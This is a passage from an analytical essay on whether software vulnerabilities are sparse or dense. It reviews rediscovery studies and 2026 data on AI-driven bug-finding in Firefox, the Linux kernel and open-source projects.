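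Ozment tested the assumption with Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because a second finder counted only if they reported the flaw before Microsoft patched it, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone who did.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) applied much the same method to 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw.

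| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The figures depend heavily on record-keeping. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, the best-known double discovery. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is also difficult. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), the slides for a Black Hat panel that summer, gave figures of 6.2% for Chrome and 10.1% overall. The October revision, which has the figures in the table, followed a manual check of Chrome's duplicates. Some had come from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice.

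*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, reported a much lower figure from a different kind of data. It used records from 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits, obtained from a private group whose collection Ablon and Bogart considered similar to a government's. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities the group was holding. In a typical 90-day period, the figure was 0.87%. By comparison, Herr and colleagues had found second reports within three months for 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws.

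Part of the gap comes from who was looking for flaws. The Harvard data cover collisions among people who report flaws to the maker, often using similar tools and soon after one another. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that a secretive group already knew about. Ablon and Bogart suggested that such groups look for different flaws and use different techniques, such as reading code by hand instead of feeding a program random input.

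RAND's 5.76% may also understate the risk that secret vulnerabilities would be exposed. It is a median, and the rate varied widely from year to year. For the 127 exploits with suitable dates, Ablon and Bogart separately estimated an average life of 6.9 years before public disclosure. Under their model's assumption of constant risk, that means losing about 13% a year. The calculation leaves out flaws in abandoned products and flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code, so the two rates describe different groups of exploits. Still, the choice of rate matters for Geer's plan, because a rival with 100 secret vulnerabilities would have about 74 left after five years at 5.76% a year, but only 48 at about 13%.

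RAND's data more closely resemble the stockpiles Geer wanted to destroy, but they were collected without the tenfold bounty he proposed, which would have drawn in more searchers and probably raised the rate. Neither team measured how often two governments hold the same secret flaw, which would require seeing both stockpiles.

Low rediscovery does not settle the question of density either, because, as Ablon and Bogart noted, it could mean that vulnerabilities are dense or just that they are very hard to find. Most of the exploit developers they interviewed said that their exploits usually stopped working because the code changed, and less often because somebody rediscovered the flaw. So changing code can remove vulnerabilities nobody has reported, as well as add new ones.

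These rediscovery figures date from before AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers, so they are a poor guide to the current rate. Ozment's first explanation for rediscovery was that people use similar tools. Searchers who give the same code to the same AI model may therefore find the same flaws much more often than the people in these studies did.

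## The question applied to AI bug-finding

In June 2025, when AI models were beginning to find flaws in real software, Geer returned to the question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. He and Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who had joined OpenAI, put it at the top of their "pyramid of unknowns". In 2014 Geer had believed vulnerabilities were sparse enough for his plan to work, but this time he and Aitel gave no answer. They came closest when they remarked that bugs are abundant, while the skill to turn one into a successful attack is rare, "at least for now".

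They added that the question might be moot if AI tools began to neutralise entire classes of vulnerability. If six thousand flaws share one cause, a single change could remove them all. Human engineers made a change of this kind to Firefox. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox, the restricted process that runs websites' code, by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers froze the templates by default instead of fixing each case. When Mozilla later used AI models to attack the browser, the models tried this route many times and the new design stopped them. But such a change leaves every other class of flaw in place, and the question still applies to those.

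AI models have since passed the limits that Aitel and Geer saw in them. They thought models could take in too little of a large program at once and had many obstacles to overcome before they could read code for bugs better than even an average person. They considered judging whether a flaw was exploitable "firmly beyond current AI capabilities". Ten months later, the Firefox team wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber had written working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026).

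### HackerOne's case that flaws were always dense

Aggarwal and Singh, two executives at the bug-bounty company HackerOne, argued in April 2026 that vulnerabilities "were always dense" and that people hadn't noticed because their tools caught so few.

The argument uses removal-capture, the formula Geer borrowed from biologists. In the example, two teams of human testers find 80 flaws and then 60, which implies an original total of 320. An AI system finds 800 and then 720, which implies 8,000. All four counts are invented, and the AI estimate is as high as 8,000 only because 720 is close to 800. If the AI system had found 400 flaws the second time, the estimate would have been 1,600.

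In the example, a fall from 80 to 60 means that each human team catches a quarter of the flaws present, but a fall from 800 to 720 means that the AI catches only a tenth. A stronger searcher would catch a smaller share only if it were drawing on a larger population, including flaws that the human teams had no chance of finding. The two estimates would then cover different sets of flaws. If each AI search removed a tenth of the remaining flaws, seven searches would clear more than half of even 8,000, provided that developers fixed every flaw found and added no new ones.

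The article reports that Anthropic gave the same Firefox flaws to Mythos and to its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos produced 181. This is a large gain in exploitation, but it doesn't show how many flaws exist, because both models started from the same ones. A comparison on about a thousand open-source projects is more relevant. Opus caused around 275 low-severity crashes and Mythos 595, so Opus missed a good deal, but how much Mythos missed is unknown.

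In a competition run by DARPA, the organisers planted a known number of flaws in open-source programs. The best AI systems found 37% of them in 2024 and 86% a year later. If AI could find 86% of natural flaws, the number left would fall fast. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of searching.

HackerOne has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells help with finding and managing vulnerabilities. The article closes with a link to one such service, which customers are more likely to buy if they believe that flaws are too dense to handle one at a time.

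### How thoroughly people search

When finding flaws took scarce human labour, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the code and mostly found different flaws. By reducing the labour needed, AI could increase the share of flaws each side finds, and how many they find in common, even if the number of flaws in the program stays the same.

Take a program with 6,000 vulnerabilities, and let attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with

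6,000 × p × (1 − p).

When each side finds 2% of the flaws, attackers have about 118 they can use. When each side finds 50%, attackers have 1,500. Their supply drops below 118 only when both sides find more than 98%. An AI tool that helped both sides equally would therefore make defenders worse off for quite a while before making them better off.

The bad period would be shorter if defenders got the tools first. That was the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which has given selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos since April 2026. The period would also be shorter if both sides used similar models and found the same flaws, since each fix would then be more likely to remove a flaw that attackers had also found. Slow updates lengthen the period. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that a freely downloadable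 model could exploit flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received them.

Schneier returned to the question in April 2026, in the Schneier on Security essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, which is about programs that AI writes on demand. In 2014 he had thought vulnerabilities seemed plentiful. The essay's "Unknown No. 4" includes how plentiful they are, how easy they are to find, and whether AI can find the subtle ones. He expected AI to clear out the obvious flaws first, leaving those that would cost more to find and be worth more to attackers. He thought new software would favour defenders, who can search it before release, and that attackers would concentrate on old software that nobody can reliably patch, such as the code in many internet-connected devices.

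The Firefox team was more confident. "The defects are finite", it wrote in April, and defenders could finally find them all. It reasoned that people design Firefox in modules so that they can reason about it, and it had seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It made an exception for AI-written code that grows beyond human comprehension, where bugs might become more complex as fast as the tools improve. Saying that defects are finite is also a weaker claim than saying they are sparse, because a finite number, such as six thousand, can still be large.

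Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, disputed that anyone could find every vulnerability. Some flaws are visible in the code, such as errors that corrupt memory. Others depend on rules that nobody wrote down. In his example, a hospital allows only doctors with US citizenship to see certain records, but its program also shows them to nurse practitioners with US citizenship. An AI reading the code can't know that this is wrong. Mathematical proof doesn't solve the problem, because a proof covers only the properties somebody specified, under assumptions that may fail.

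Saxe also doubted that anyone could tell when the supply of bugs had run out. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake, who compared bug-hunting to fishing in a murky lake. When the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or the angler may need a net. This is a direct objection to removal-capture. The flaws Saxe described that break unwritten rules are probably a smaller problem for Firefox, where many of the flaws were memory errors, than for business software with many permissions.

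### Firefox

Firefox is the best-documented case of repeated AI searches in one program. In early 2026 Opus 4.6 searched roughly 6,000 Firefox files over two weeks and produced 112 bug reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 as vulnerabilities and gave them CVEs, the standard public catalogue numbers. It then searched with an early version of Mythos, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 more vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

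Putting 22 and 271 into the removal-capture formula gives a total of about minus two flaws. The formula fails because the two searches were very different. Mozilla had switched models and built its own harness, the software that directs a model and lets it check suspected flaws by running code.

The result does show that Firefox had many more vulnerabilities than a decade of Mozilla's own testing and bounties had found, and that the low rate of earlier reports was no sign that they were running out. Mozilla shipped some 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, then 423 in April 2026. One of the newly found flaws was 15 years old and another was 20.

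It is harder to tell whether the supply has fallen since. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 security fixes (News Wire, *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes*, 2026). That looks like a decline from Firefox 150, but Mozilla moved to faster releases in September, so each one covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds internally instead of grouping them. They warn that CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure of security.

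In November Bot Mutiny reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. This is fewer than half of the 180 that Mythos had found in the spring, but it is only weak evidence that the supply is shrinking, because a different company ran a different model with an unknown amount of effort. The 81 do show that serious flaws remained after Mythos and months of further scanning.

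Security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

### The Linux kernel

Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described another series of searches in his keynote at Black Hat USA 2026. He and his undergraduate students searched the Linux kernel and compared their results with the 479 vulnerabilities that Mythos had reportedly found there. According to WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, they found around 300 with older GPT models. They found around 600 after giving three GPT models a workflow like the one used with Mythos, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

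The team found more flaws each time because its method improved, so the totals cannot show whether the flaws were running out. They do show that the first total mostly reflected how well the method worked, rather than how many flaws the kernel had. The team also found flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes, so many probably stayed in the kernel while the search continued.

OpenAI tested two models on that kernel using the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 vulnerabilities and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166, so the better model alone raised the yield almost sixfold. As in HackerOne's example, the number of flaws that could be exploited rose even though the kernel had not got worse.

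Lists like these could support a capture-recapture estimate. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities in all. The estimated total would be about 3,450 if 500 of those were also among Arizona's 1,000, and about 34,500 if only 50 were. Both estimates would be too low if the two groups' models tended to find the same easy flaws.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run that validated the 948 flaws and generated patches for them at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw lets someone with limited access to a machine gain more control of it. At $1,270 each, finding six thousand flaws would cost $7.6 million, a tiny fraction of what Geer's tenfold bids might have totaled. The cost per flaw would presumably rise as the easier ones were found, and the figure excludes the time people must spend reviewing the patches.

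### Candidates, confirmed flaws and fixes

Depletion requires fixes, and in much open-source software these lag far behind discovery. Anthropic has been scanning open-source projects with its own models since the spring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the position on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 |
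| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Listed as fixed | 217 |

The first number is weak evidence about density. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked, and at that rate the 31,590 unchecked ones would contain nearly 30,000 more real flaws. But the checked ones may not be typical. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, found that maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. That service leaves more of the checking to the projects. At curl's acceptance rate of 44%, the unchecked candidates would contain about 14,000 real flaws.

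The gap between findings and fixes has been widening. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, there were almost 12,000 more findings and 15 more fixes. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck.

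However, the ledger understates the repairs because it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches in open-source projects by the end of November, so the ledger's count for those projects also lagged or used a different method. Even 629 is only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had disclosed. With so few confirmed patches, a second scan of these projects would mostly find the same flaws again, whether the total number of flaws was large or small.

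Density varied widely in a broader survey. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks scanned 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities by rerunning working attacks in a clean environment. The average was 3.6 per project, but hardly any group of projects was near it. The 2,197 JavaScript and TypeScript projects averaged 1.3, while 17 PHP projects, many of them large web platforms, averaged 161. By Geer's arithmetic, fixing one flaw greatly improves a typical JavaScript package but barely improves a PHP platform. This fits Guido's view that density is a property of individual programs.

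The total may count some flaws more than once. Unit 42 also listed 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a vulnerable component through its own code. If these are part of the 14,090, the number of separate flaws is closer to 10,000. Palo Alto Networks sells a service that blocks attacks on unpatched software, so it too benefits from a high total.

Unit 42's most useful evidence on density comes from a side experiment in which several AI models searched the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, 185 of which no other model found. Such a small overlap usually suggests that there are many flaws, although models with different strengths would produce the same pattern. The models found the same flaws more often in small packages, which suggests that those packages have few flaws.

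Only 85 of the 14,090 findings matched public records, most of which were published two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found the flaw. This 0.6% match rate is about as low as the rediscovery rate in RAND's data, which predates AI bug-finding. The 0.6% is a minimum, because other searchers may have found many of the remaining flaws but not yet published them.

Duplicate reports are common at curl. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), attributes them to several people running the same tools. Together with Unit 42's experiment, this suggests that the rate of rediscovery now depends heavily on whether searchers use the same model. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also rose from 2 in September to 1,654 in November, but some of those may be the result of its own scanner reporting the same flaw twice.

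Curl had stopped paying bounties in February because of worthless AI-written reports. Many good reports still arrived afterward, so high payments of the kind Geer proposed are no longer the only way to attract searchers. Stenberg observed that new findings "tend to be less serious" and thought the wave would probably slow eventually. Both would be expected if the serious flaws in a heavily searched program were running out. But more sensitive tools would also find more trivial flaws, and Stenberg expected the number of reports to keep rising for now.

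### Flaws that attackers used

VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. The rate for all vulnerabilities was about the same. These attacks were on real systems, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic produced their exploits in tests.

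The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reported that the number of published CVEs grew 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited grew 10%, to 495. Attackers seem to have been limited by time or motive rather than by a shortage of flaws. If so, removing flaws they would never have used does little to hinder them, as in Geer's case where vulnerabilities are dense. But the number of exploited flaws would also stay low if defenders were fixing the dangerous ones before attackers reached them.

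The figures are also early. Project Glasswing began only in April, similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May, and evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a flaw is public. VulnCheck's data cover only published flaws, so they leave out the secret stockpiles that Geer wanted to empty.
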